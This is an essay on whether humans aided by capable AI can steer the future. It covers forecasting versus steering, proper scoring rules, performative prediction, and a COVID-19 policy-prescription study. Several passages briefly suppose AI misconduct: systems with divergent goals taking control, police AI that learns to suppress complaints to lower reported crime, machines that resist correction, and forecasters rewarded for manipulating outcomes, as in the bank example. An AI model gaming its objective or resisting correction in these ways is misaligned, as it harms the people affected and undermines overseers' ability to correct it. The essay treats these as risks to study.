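# Whether humans working with capable machines can bring about a chosen future, not only forecast one

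## The claim and the premises it needs

A forecast estimates how likely various outcomes are, and people score it against what then happens. A plan is a set of actions meant to bring about one of those outcomes. Since about 1960, engineers and computer scientists have argued that computers would help people plan and decide as well as calculate. Some now hold that people working with capable machines can choose a future and bring it about, where earlier generations could at best predict what was coming. A capable machine here means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at the task in question, including predicting and planning. The dispute is partly technical (whether such machines plan well enough, and whether they keep to the aims people give them) and partly political, since people would also have to agree on a future and hold to it.

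### A ship and its autopilot

Suppose a cargo ship with an autopilot is sailing from Lisbon to Halifax, and the weather service gives a 70 per cent chance of a storm on the northern route. That is a forecast. It gives the crew no power over the storm, and a single voyage cannot show whether it was good. If the service forecasts well, storms should occur on about seven in ten of the occasions when it gives that figure. An aim is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, toward which someone steers. The captain's aim is to reach Halifax by Friday with the cargo dry, but she would rather arrive late than with wet cargo. Steering means choosing actions, such as taking the southern route or turning the rudder, so that outcomes move toward the aim.

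A ship's autopilot measures the heading, compares it with the one the crew has set, and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. Measuring the result of an action and using it to correct the next one is called feedback. Feedback can hold a ship on course through a crosswind that nobody forecast, provided the compass is accurate and the ship responds to the rudder in time.

If an officer must approve every change of course before the rudder moves, the ship has a human in the loop. If the autopilot changes course by itself while the officer watches, with the authority to stop it, change its settings or reverse what it has done, the officer exercises oversight. The officer has control only if they can actually set the aim and correct the course. An officer who approves each change without looking at the chart is in the loop but does not control the ship. Nor does an officer who may switch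 off the autopilot but has forgotten how to steer by hand, though that officer has a kind of oversight.

### The strong form of the claim

*Better Future through AI* (2019), by Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant, states the claim with little hedging. They predict AI's future from the history of the personal computer and the web, which they say both passed through four phases. First, standards let products work together. Then better interfaces opened them to non-experts, consumers began to make things with them, and finally they became infrastructure that everyday life depends on. They expect AI to follow the same path, and in its last phase to run business operations and optimise government policy, transport, farming and health care.

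The claim about human fate belongs to that last phase, when AI will prescribe as well as predict, working out which decisions would achieve a given objective. Only people can define the objectives, so a society must first decide what it wants to be and then direct AI to look for ways of getting there. The paper's example is a society that combines growth and productivity with low cost, less environmental harm, equal access and diversity. According to the paper, past societies decided badly because special interests, historical inertia and personal agendas obscured the decisions. AI will provide tools to get round these, and people will for the first time be "in control of our own fate". The paper calls it a common misconception that AI is uncontrollable and will eventually take over.

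The paper supports this with a historical analogy, but the history it gives is mixed. By its own account, computing left a handful of cloud companies with significant control over everyday activities, and the web made it easy for fake news to spread. It is hard to identify when a society chose either result. The paper also does not explain why special interests, if they distort decisions now, would not just as easily distort the choice of objectives or own the machines. Its statement that only people can define objectives is ambiguous. It could be a claim about what machines are able to do, which could become false, or a rule about what people should keep for themselves, which holds only as long as people obey it.

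### Where the idea came from

The division of labour in this picture, with people setting goals and machines finding the means, is almost sixty years older. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. His evidence was a small study of himself. In 1957 he tried to track his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time searching, calculating and plotting graphs to get into a position to think. He was embarrassed by how much his choice of what to attempt depended on whether the clerical work was feasible. A machine that took over that work would therefore change which problems a person could take on.

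Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He wrote that people would supply the goals and the motivation "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede thinking in the distant future to machines alone. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do militarily significant thinking by themselves around 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

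Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave a more practical motive. He argued that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, and that solutions were becoming more urgent. He proposed treating a trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system, and improving the whole. In his best-known illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", keeps track of the consequences. The computer calculates that a certain window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Because the architect gets this forecast while the window is still a drawing, he can move the window to prevent the glare.

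Augmentation, a term that comes from Engelbart, means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy also requires the pair to do better than the machine alone. Licklider and Engelbart argued for augmentation. The comparison with the machine alone hardly arose in their day, because few computers could do the work without a person.

The contrast between predicting a future and making one comes from Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography. In *Inventing the Future* (1963), he wrote, "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented" (Quote Investigator, 2012). He argued that rational thinking, even with any conceivable computer, can only map the possibilities as they look today. Tomorrow one of them will have come true and the map will be different. Inventions keep adding possibilities, "for good or for evil", so the power to make futures also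 makes forecasting harder.

Later versions dropped this difficulty. The computer scientist Alan Kay told planners from Xerox in 1971 that the best way to predict the future is to invent it, and in 1983 he concluded that people should "decide what we want and then make it happen". Gabor had not promised that inventors would know what they were bringing about. *You can’t predict the future by inventing it* replies that inventions do change the future, but nobody can foresee their effects several decades on. Gabor's own record gives this some support. In 1962, according to TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*, he thought that sending documents over telephone wires was possible only in principle, because the equipment would stay too expensive.

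Gabor saw a use for computers, but he left the choice of a future to people. *Inventing the Future* (1971), a *Management Decision* article that shares its title with his book, presents him as believing that shaping the world is largely a matter of free human choice, a task for humanists, poets and writers rather than machines. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1972) reported that Gabor wanted the computer models of Jay Forrester and Dennis Meadows, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to help keep a future society stable. The reviewer objected that such models are no better than their assumptions, an objection that applies equally to any machine that prescribes policy from a model of society.

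### A more cautious version

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, argue that competition has shaped history more than deliberate attempts to realise human values. Farming societies could feed more people, and gradually killed off the hunter-gatherers who did not take up agriculture. States that failed to industrialise fell behind those that did. They also cite Japan, which largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept a social order dominated by samurai for more than two hundred years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced the country to take up firearms again, along with Western customs that its elite did not want.

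The Japanese case also counts against the idea that earlier generations could only predict. A ruling class without computers chose a state of affairs and maintained it for two centuries. The rulers lost control when stronger outsiders arrived, and better forecasting would not obviously have saved them.

Clarke and Whittlestone think that advanced AI could loosen the grip of competition, and they describe three ways in which it could give people more say over the future:

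- Better cooperation. AI systems might be better than people at making commitments that others can believe, so that rivals could avoid wars and arms races and spend the resources on something they value.
- Faster moral progress. An AI system could question people in the manner of Socrates, clarify their concepts and point out their biases. The authors doubt that earlier progress always matters in the long run, since it might have come anyway. It would matter if it came before a decision that nobody can reverse.
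- Fewer external hazards. AI could help people to understand and reduce dangers such as climate change, for example by speeding the search for materials that store energy.

The paper draws these possibilities from a survey of the literature and assigns them no probabilities. It also describes two ways people could lose what potential they have. AI systems with goals different from human ones might take control. Or competition might continue in a worse form, for instance among simulated people, who could come under pressure to edit their own preferences to be more productive and would have no biological need for even minimal well-being. According to the paper, on present trends more effort goes into the kinds of AI that worsen conflict than into those that help cooperation.

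Their most useful caution is that a future under greater human control need not be better than one that competition produces. They define greater control as a greater ability of at least some subset of humanity to shape the future according to its values, so a small group that used AI to rule the world for centuries would meet the definition. Whether the future is better depends on whose values prevail and how far those values represent everyone else's.

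### Seven premises

None of these writers sets out a formal argument that people working with capable machines can choose a future and bring it about. Such an argument needs at least the following premises.

1. Planning: the team can find actions that lead to the aim. The captain needs a route that her ship can actually sail. Engelbart's architect has this on the scale of one building, and Miikkulainen and colleagues expect it for whole societies.
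2. Feedback: the team can correct course when its forecasts fail. If Gabor was right that the map of possibilities changes every day, a plan that nobody revises will soon be out of date.
3. Contribution: the people in the team affect the result. Had the ship made the same voyage with an empty bridge, the crew would have got what it wanted without having brought it about. The premise asks for less than synergy, because a captain who does nothing except name the port still makes a difference.
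4. Correction: the machine keeps to the aim and accepts being corrected. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine police systems that developers have trained to lower reported crime, and that learn to suppress complaints. If people could no longer correct or stop what machines do, the result would be loss of control.
5. Shared aim: the people concerned can settle on one. The objectives that Miikkulainen and colleagues list can pull against each other, and no machine can say how much growth a cleaner river is worth until someone has given it an answer or a rule for finding one.
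6. Joint action: rivals do not force each other off course. Two captains racing through fog for the same berth may both wish that both would slow down, while neither gains by slowing alone. This is a coordination problem, in which each party's best separate choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together.
7. Lasting influence: people keep their hold as machines take over the work. This can fail even if every machine is obedient, as it does on a ship whose officers no longer know how to navigate. Licklider's remark about the early years is an early doubt about it.

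The premises are not independent. Good feedback can make up for poor planning where mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly, and a machine that resists correction would also prevent people from having lasting influence. Still, all seven premises are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances, but it shows how someone can find every premise fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

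### How much the claim promises

"Choosing a future" can refer to three claims of very different strength, and how firmly each premise must hold depends on which claim is meant.

The weakest version of the claim is that people working with capable machines can avoid some bad outcomes. People who only want to avoid disaster can accept many different futures. They need to agree on what would count as a disaster, which is usually easier than agreeing on which future to aim for, and they can rely on rough forecasts as long as they keep a margin of safety. The hazards that Clarke and Whittlestone hope to reduce are outcomes of this kind.

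A stronger claim is that humans and machines together can reach a particular near-term outcome, such as arriving in Halifax by Friday, or lowering a country's emissions within ten years with no loss of income. The team has to find a way to reach that outcome, and the people concerned have to prefer it to the alternatives. A near-term aim has the advantage that the team can measure progress while there is still time to change course, and most of those who chose the aim will live to see whether they achieved it.

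The third and strongest claim is that humans working with capable machines can settle the long-run course of civilisation. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest a hundred years after the decision as an example of when the far future begins. Over that span, the people who choose get almost no feedback on the final result. Their choice lasts only if later generations keep to it or if something makes it very hard to undo. A lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very hard to change for a very long time, and it would preserve a mistake just as it would a good decision. Miikkulainen and colleagues write of fate, which suggests this third claim, but a government could pursue their example objectives within a few terms of office. Success with goals of that size would be evidence for the second claim but almost none for the third.

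## How forecasting differs from steering

The ship's weather service succeeds if the percentages it forecasts prove reliable, while the captain succeeds if the ship arrives as she wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, base their account of intelligence on this difference. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, they define intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, and they divide that work into prediction and steering. The stock market predicts in a narrow field, since today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers, since it brings the game to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

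### Why good forecasters converge

Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of a storm, and her employer pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports 80 per cent, she earns 0.8 on eight days in ten and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 that the calm days add to the average.) If she reports 100 per cent, she earns 1 on eight days in ten and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.8, so she is paid more for claiming a certainty she does not have.

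The remedy is to pay her the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so every payment becomes a penalty, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The table shows her average result for various reports when the true chance is 80 per cent, using base-2 logarithms.

| Reported chance of a storm | Average if paid the probability | Average if paid its logarithm |
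|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.85 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. If the true chance of an event is p and she reports q, her average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and there are others, including one based on squared error. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the logarithm because it gives the same total whether a forecaster answers one question (will it be blue and dry outside?) or splits it into two (will the sky be blue, and if so, will the ground be dry?).

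Forecasters who know more also score better. Suppose storms strike seven voyages in ten. A forecaster who always says 70 per cent matches the long-run frequency and has an average penalty of 0.88. A better-informed rival says 90 per cent before three-quarters of the voyages and 10 per cent before the rest. If storms follow at those rates, the two forecasters are equally reliable, but the rival's average penalty is only 0.47. Forecasters who keep improving will therefore approach the same numbers if they have the same evidence, but they can still reasonably disagree if their evidence differs.

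### Why skilled steerers need not converge

Two captains can accept the same forecast and choose different routes without either making a mistake. Suppose both accept that there is a 70 per cent chance of a storm on the northern route. That route is fast, but a storm would soak the cargo. The southern route is safe but slow. The first captain carries grain. On her own scale, she gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 8 to arriving late and dry, and 0 to arriving wet. The northern route is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 to her and the southern route 8, so she sails south. The second captain carries steel pipes and loses his contract if he is late. He gives 10 to arriving on time and dry, 9 to arriving on time and wet, and 0 to arriving late. The northern route is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3 to him and the southern route 0, so he sails north.

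A set of numbers like these is a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Their theorem does not restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that aims cannot, so forecasters' predictions converge as they become more accurate, but their aims do not.

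They think steering is a matter of taste only in the choice of destination. An instructor can teach someone to drive well without knowing where the pupil will want to go. In their view, this free choice makes aims harder to engineer than predictions, because more data and computing power tend to correct a bad prediction, while no simple score can measure how close a machine's aim is to the one its makers wanted. The theorem, though, proves only that a skilled steerer could have almost any aim. It does not show which aims training will produce. The premise about correction covers whether a machine can have aims different from ours.

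### Measuring steering in bits

Steering can make the future easier to forecast. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive, because he knows where his friend wants to go and that his friend can drive. One reader replied that this is not mysterious, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. Like the ship's autopilot, the thermostat steers with hardly any forecasting.

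Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring steering in bits. The method ranks the possible outcomes by the steerer's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one reached. The number of bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. If someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two in eight are at least as good, which makes 2 bits. If someone wants one particular setting of a panel of ten switches and gets it, they have achieved one of 1,024 possible settings, which makes 10 bits, or one for each switch.

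The measure suits the panel because everybody would count its settings in the same way. Most outcomes can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a ship could have ended up in any of 16 harbours and reached the one its captain wanted. Counting harbours gives 4 bits, but if half of all the berths are in that harbour, counting berths gives only 1 bit.

One way to measure steering is to weight each outcome by how likely it would be if nobody were steering. The result depends on a guess about what would happen without the steerer. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, thought this guess was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score, in bits, may depend more on the surroundings than on the person.

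Other weaknesses would remain even if everyone agreed on the count:

- The measure uses only the order of preference. Reaching the second best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. The 2023 review tried to repair this by measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome, but then the mere addition of an imaginary catastrophe, with no chance of happening, changes the score. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the score comes to Yudkowsky's original figure, which ignores the size of the gaps.
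- It ignores effort. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it takes no account of how many attempts the steerer made, and that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals.
- It needs the aim in advance. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone who may name the aim afterwards can claim 30 bits for doing nothing.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and offered it as a standard for thinking about them. The measure works for switches and chess positions, but for the long-run course of a civilisation, nobody has an agreed list of outcomes, let alone their probabilities without human choice. So nobody can yet measure whether we have "more control over the future than our ancestors had".

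### Forecasting takes some steering

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine that only forecasts could be very good at it, though such a machine might seem a safe way to get the benefit of prediction without handing over any choice. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering the equations that govern it, which means designing an experiment, building the apparatus, and changing the plan if it turns out to need stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a choice of means to an end. A forecaster that is good at hard questions must therefore be able to pursue goals, even if its only goal is a better forecast.

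The argument is strongest for new and difficult questions. A program that computes tide tables from known equations is close to a pure forecaster, since it chooses nothing that matters. It also matters what the forecaster steers. A laboratory that orders stronger magnets is steering its own research, which need not affect the storm or the epidemic it wants to predict. Still, as in this example, a forecaster with access to money, instruments and people can change the world before it publishes a forecast.

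### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast creates another difficulty, because it can change the outcome. Morgenstern, known for the utility theorem, was among the first to raise this problem. In a 1928 thesis, he argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Some forecasts defeat themselves, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it. Others fulfil themselves, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film, displays it prominently, and so gets the click.

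In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which has no effect on the outcome, from a public one, and asked when a public forecast of prices could still come true. In a separate paper that year, Herbert Simon asked the same about elections, in which a poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three argued that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

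The proof needs only school mathematics. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome then cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast moves smoothly from 0 to 1, the outcome minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less, so it must equal zero at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true after everyone has heard it.

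Suppose that next month's cases in an epidemic, in thousands, will equal 20 minus 0.4 times the health agency's published forecast, because a higher forecast makes people more careful. If the agency publishes 20, only 12 thousand people fall ill. If it publishes 12 the next time, people relax and 15.2 thousand fall ill. The only forecast F that comes true satisfies F = 20 − 0.4F, which gives about 14.3. If the conditions repeat, the agency can find this number by publishing each result as its next forecast. The error changes sign and shrinks to 40 per cent of its size each time, so the forecasts run 20, 12, 15.2, 13.9, 14.4 and settle. If people reacted more strongly, with cases equal to 20 minus 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 8 would still come true, but the same procedure would move further from it each time.

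Continuity is a strong assumption. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that people seldom respond smoothly, and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. Many decisions depend on a threshold. A school counsellor may help every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain figure and no others, so the outcome jumps at that figure.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose at random between several numbers can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. The method learns from repeated trials, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. This answers Morgenstern only for forecasters who can repeat the trial, which someone forecasting a war or a single election cannot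 do.

Perdomo also shows that such a forecast may be of little use. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher, so no single forecast can match the probability. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a slightly higher figure will be right on average, because the errors cancel, but her forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss. If she forecast zero instead, the event would happen only one time in a hundred, and she would rarely be wrong. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer.

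### A bank with two true forecasts

That conclusion is safe only if the more predictable outcome is also the better one. Suppose a bank's depositors all follow one respected forecaster. If she publishes a 50 per cent or lower chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails only if its loans go bad, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If she publishes a higher figure, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. She would therefore be right whether she published 10 per cent or 99 per cent.

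No amount of data about the bank can determine which forecast she should publish, because each becomes correct once she publishes it. If she publishes 10 per cent because she wants the bank to survive, she is steering, even though she has only made an honest forecast. If she chooses by tossing a coin, she still affects the outcome but does not steer it, because no aim guides her choice.

If an employer pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score, she has a reason to steer the outcome. Her average penalty is 0.47 if she publishes a 10 per cent chance that the bank will fail and 0.08 if she publishes 99 per cent, because a near-certain failure is easier to forecast than a probable survival. The same rule encouraged honesty when she forecast the storm, but here it gives her a financial incentive to publish the higher figure and ruin the bank.

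Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, used a general model to show that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. He proposed a different class of rules, in a model where the employer can also audit the expert, for instance by demanding the documents behind a figure. Even an expert who does not care which outcome occurs may misreport her beliefs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that the report that maximises an expert's expected score generally differs from what she believes will happen once she has made it. In their simulations of a toy problem, the error was often more than 5 to 10 per cent. For questions with two possible answers, they could design rules that brought the best report as close as they liked to an honest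 one, provided the forecast had only limited influence. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two answers.

Most choices about the future have more than two possible outcomes, so an organisation that trains a machine to forecast and then acts on its published forecasts cannot assume that a proper scoring rule will keep those forecasts honest. The simulations do not show how large the effect would be outside a toy problem.

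### Learning and steering in the same forecast

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model cannot affect the source of its data. In 2020 Perdomo and others dropped this assumption and named the resulting field performative prediction. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the framework, each model brings about its own distribution of data once in use, and its real error is its error on that distribution. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error once in use. A stable model need not be optimal, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

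They split a new model's error into two parts. The first is its error under current conditions, and reducing that is learning. The second is the change in its error that comes from putting it to use, and reducing that is what they call steering. In the epidemic example, the agency publishes a forecast of 20 thousand cases, and the data then show 12 thousand. A new forecast of 12 thousand fits those data perfectly, so its learning error is zero, but once it is public 15.2 thousand people fall ill and the squared error, counting cases in thousands, is 10.2. A forecast of 14.3 thousand fits the old data worse, with a squared error of 5.2, but has no error once people have reacted to it.

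In this framework, steering means moving the data towards whatever the forecaster counts as success, which might be accuracy, profit or public health. If the agency cared only about keeping cases down, it would publish 50, and by the formula nobody would fall ill. The forecast would be wildly wrong, and people would soon stop believing the agency, so it would stop working. Schools can pursue the same kind of aim more honestly. A system that warns teachers which pupils may drop out does its job if the teachers step in and those pupils stay, but scoring it on accuracy alone would count these successes as failures.

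How far a forecaster can steer people depends on whom its forecasts reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it. A firm with none has to accept conditions as they are. In the simple economic model they discuss, a monopoly has the most power, and two competing services that are perfect substitutes have none. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that firms with a lot of this power can use predictive models to steer people towards whatever is most profitable for the firm. A forecast that nobody sees or uses changes nothing, so the paper overstates these effects in claiming that they occur whenever forecasts concern people.

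The effect also appears in experiments. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes one in which 201 people faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted and what followed. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the participants adapted to it, although its method of predicting never changed. They did not notice any improvement and kept estimating its accuracy at about 57.6 per cent. The effect was modest and the task artificial, but anyone who looked only at the rising accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the AI had become better at predicting.

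### Who selects the outcome

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible decision. Suppose a government will close schools if it hears that a wave of infection is coming, and that closing them will prevent the wave. Whether the forecaster predicts a wave or no wave, the government's response will make the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a similar case, about Covid-19, and proposes giving two forecasts instead, one for if the government acts and one for if it does not. The forecaster can then correctly say that a wave will come if schools stay open but not if they close, whatever the government goes on to do. Good forecasters can again converge on a single right answer, and the decision is left to the government.

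The ship's weather service already works like this, since its 70 per cent figure is the chance of a storm if the ship takes the northern route. The method has two limits. First, it works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on, so it would not help the bank unless the forecaster gave separate figures for a run and for no run. Second, nobody can check the forecast for an option that was not taken, so a forecaster who wants the ship to go south can exaggerate the danger in the north, and if the captain believes him, nobody can show that he was wrong.

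The same model can therefore be used to shape the future or only to forecast it. It can supply a private estimate, a conditional forecast for a ship's captain, or the public figure that determines whether a bank survives. These uses differ in who selects among the outcomes that could still happen. On the ship, the captain does, as long as the forecasts she gets are honest. In the bank, whoever decides which of two true figures to publish selects the outcome, and the depositors may never know that anyone made a choice. In the epidemic, an agency that insists on accuracy has only one figure it can publish, but it can still choose whether to publish at all. If people who hear no forecast take no precautions, publishing nothing leads to 20 thousand cases instead of 14.3 thousand.

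On this reading, earlier generations did more than predict. Morgenstern was writing about forecasters with enough authority to affect an economy, and any government that acted on a conditional warning was choosing between futures. Capable machines could widen the choice by finding more reachable outcomes and forecasting more accurately which actions lead to each. To use such forecasts, someone still has to search through the possible actions and choose a sequence, which is planning with a learned model.

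## How a forecasting model is turned into a plan

*Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for planning with a learned model from Cognizant, the company whose researchers made the strong claim in *Better Future through AI*. The method is a fair test of the planning premise because, as in the claim, people decide which outcomes matter and a machine searches for actions that lead to them. It uses two models: the Predictor, which estimates the outcome of a given action in a given situation, and the Prescriptor, which recommends an action for each situation. The Predictor is the "surrogate" in the method's name because the search tests possible actions on it instead of on real patients, customers or countries.

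### Two models and a loop

The method describes every decision by a context C, an action A and an outcome O. For the ship, the context would be its position, its cargo and the weather, the action would be a choice of route, and the outcome would be the time of arrival and the state of the cargo. The two models are then

P_d(C, A) = O for the Predictor, and P_s(C) = A for the Prescriptor.

The Predictor is a conditional forecaster, like the ship's weather service. Engineers can train it in the ordinary way, because records of past decisions contain all three parts and a program can compare each estimate with what happened. They cannot train the Prescriptor like this, because the records show what people did and nobody knows what they should have done. Good actions have to come from a search. The whole procedure is a loop:

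1. Train a Predictor on records of past decisions and their results.
2. Evolve Prescriptors, using the Predictor to score them.
3. Apply the best Prescriptor in the real world.
4. Collect the new results and add them to the records.
5. Repeat.

The second step imitates breeding. A program creates a population of small neural networks with random weights, the numbers that determine what each network recommends. Every network recommends actions for many contexts, and the Predictor estimates the outcomes. The program keeps the networks with the best estimated outcomes, combines the weights of pairs of them, changes a few at random, and scores the offspring. After many generations, the surviving networks recommend actions that the Predictor estimates will have very good outcomes. How well those actions would work in the world depends on how accurate the Predictor is.

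### The choice left to people

Most decisions involve trade-offs between outcomes. Suppose a Predictor gives the following estimates for four policies against an epidemic, with cases in thousands and cost in arbitrary units. Each of the last three columns adds cases and cost, using a different number of cost units for every thousand cases.

| Policy | Cases | Cost | Total at 0.05 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.2 |
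|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 |
| D | 70 | 6 | 9.5 | 13 | 20 |

Policy D can be ruled out because policy B leads to fewer cases and costs less. Among the remaining three policies, any that leads to fewer cases than another also costs more. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto front.

Nothing in the model chooses among policies A, B and C. Someone who thinks a thousand cases are worth less than 0.075 units of cost should prefer policy A, someone who puts the figure above 0.133 should prefer policy C, and policy B is best in between. The machine can calculate these thresholds but not the value of a case, so it hands over the whole front and a person picks a point on it. (Who that person should be is a political question.)

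People also make a less visible choice earlier, when they decide which outcomes to count and how to measure them.

### The COVID-19 study

*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the first wave of COVID-19. The context was each country's recent case numbers. The actions were eight kinds of restriction, including school closures, limits on gatherings and travel bans. A team at Oxford University recorded these daily and graded their strictness on scales from 0 to 2, 3 or 4. The outcomes were the number of new cases and the sum of the grades, which stood in for economic cost. Fully closing a country's borders (grade 4) therefore counted as twice as costly as shutting its public transport (grade 2), whatever the two actually cost.

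The Predictor used data from the previous 21 days to estimate how fast cases would grow. One neural network estimated how the disease would spread by itself, and another estimated how much the restrictions would slow it. The researchers built in an assumption that making a restriction stricter never makes it less effective. This helped when data were scarce, but the model could never predict that a restriction would backfire, as a school closure might if it sent infected children to stay with their grandparents.

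The Predictor was trained on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested on the next 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases. On average, its forecasts of a country's total were off by 42 per cent of the true figure, compared with 64 per cent for a simple linear model. The search then scored policies by their predicted results over 180 days, almost 13 times as long as the test. It evolved 250 candidate policies at a time for 110 generations, which took about 72 hours on one computer.

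For Italy on 18 May 2020, the strictest policy on the front kept every restriction at its maximum. The most lenient lifted them all, and predicted cases surged. A policy between these two lifted most restrictions but kept schools and workplaces closed, and predicted cases fell almost as fast as under the strictest one. The same pattern appeared in several countries. The researchers concluded that schools and workplaces mattered most, probably because people spend hours together indoors there. Some policies also alternated weekly between opening workplaces and partly closing them. The researchers called this creative, but noted that the model had no other way to represent a half-measure because its possible actions did not include masks or better ventilation.

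These are findings about the model, and the researchers presented them as a proof of concept, warning that the data could not yet support reliable advice to a particular country. When they applied the model to March 2020, it predicted far fewer cases under Italy's lockdown than Italy had, perhaps because Italians did not yet follow the rules strictly or because the population was older. The system's advice also changed between May and September 2020. Slides published by AI for Good, a United Nations programme, list a focus on schools and workplaces among the findings for May, but list gatherings, travel restrictions and "open schools" for September. The system may have learned from better data, or the first finding may have been unreliable, but it is hard to tell which without a trial of either recommendation.

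There was no such trial because the loop lacked its third step, as Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledged. No government had made the system part of its decisions. New data still arrived as countries imposed and lifted their own restrictions. But governments often brought in several restrictions at once, when cases were already rising, so their records are a poor guide to what would have happened if a government had followed one of the system's prescriptions.

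### What governments did with the prescriptions

The study led to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, which Cognizant sponsored. Its two phases ran from November 2020 to February 2021, according to evolution.ml's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*. The competition drew 102 teams from 23 countries. Teams first had to predict cases and then recommend policies for 235 countries and regions, using 12 kinds of measure. A single region had about 10^620 possible schedules for 90 days, far too many to check one by one. A region can follow only one policy at a time, so the organisers scored the recommendations with a predictor instead of testing them on real populations.

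The best-documented official use was of forecasts. In *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, the winning team from Valencia in Spain, report that they shared their forecasts with the president of the Valencian government during the third wave, from December 2020 to February 2021. They describe the forecasts as very accurate and valuable to the government's decisions. They make no such claim for their prescriptions, which they could not compare with real results, and they left government use of the Prescriptor to future work.

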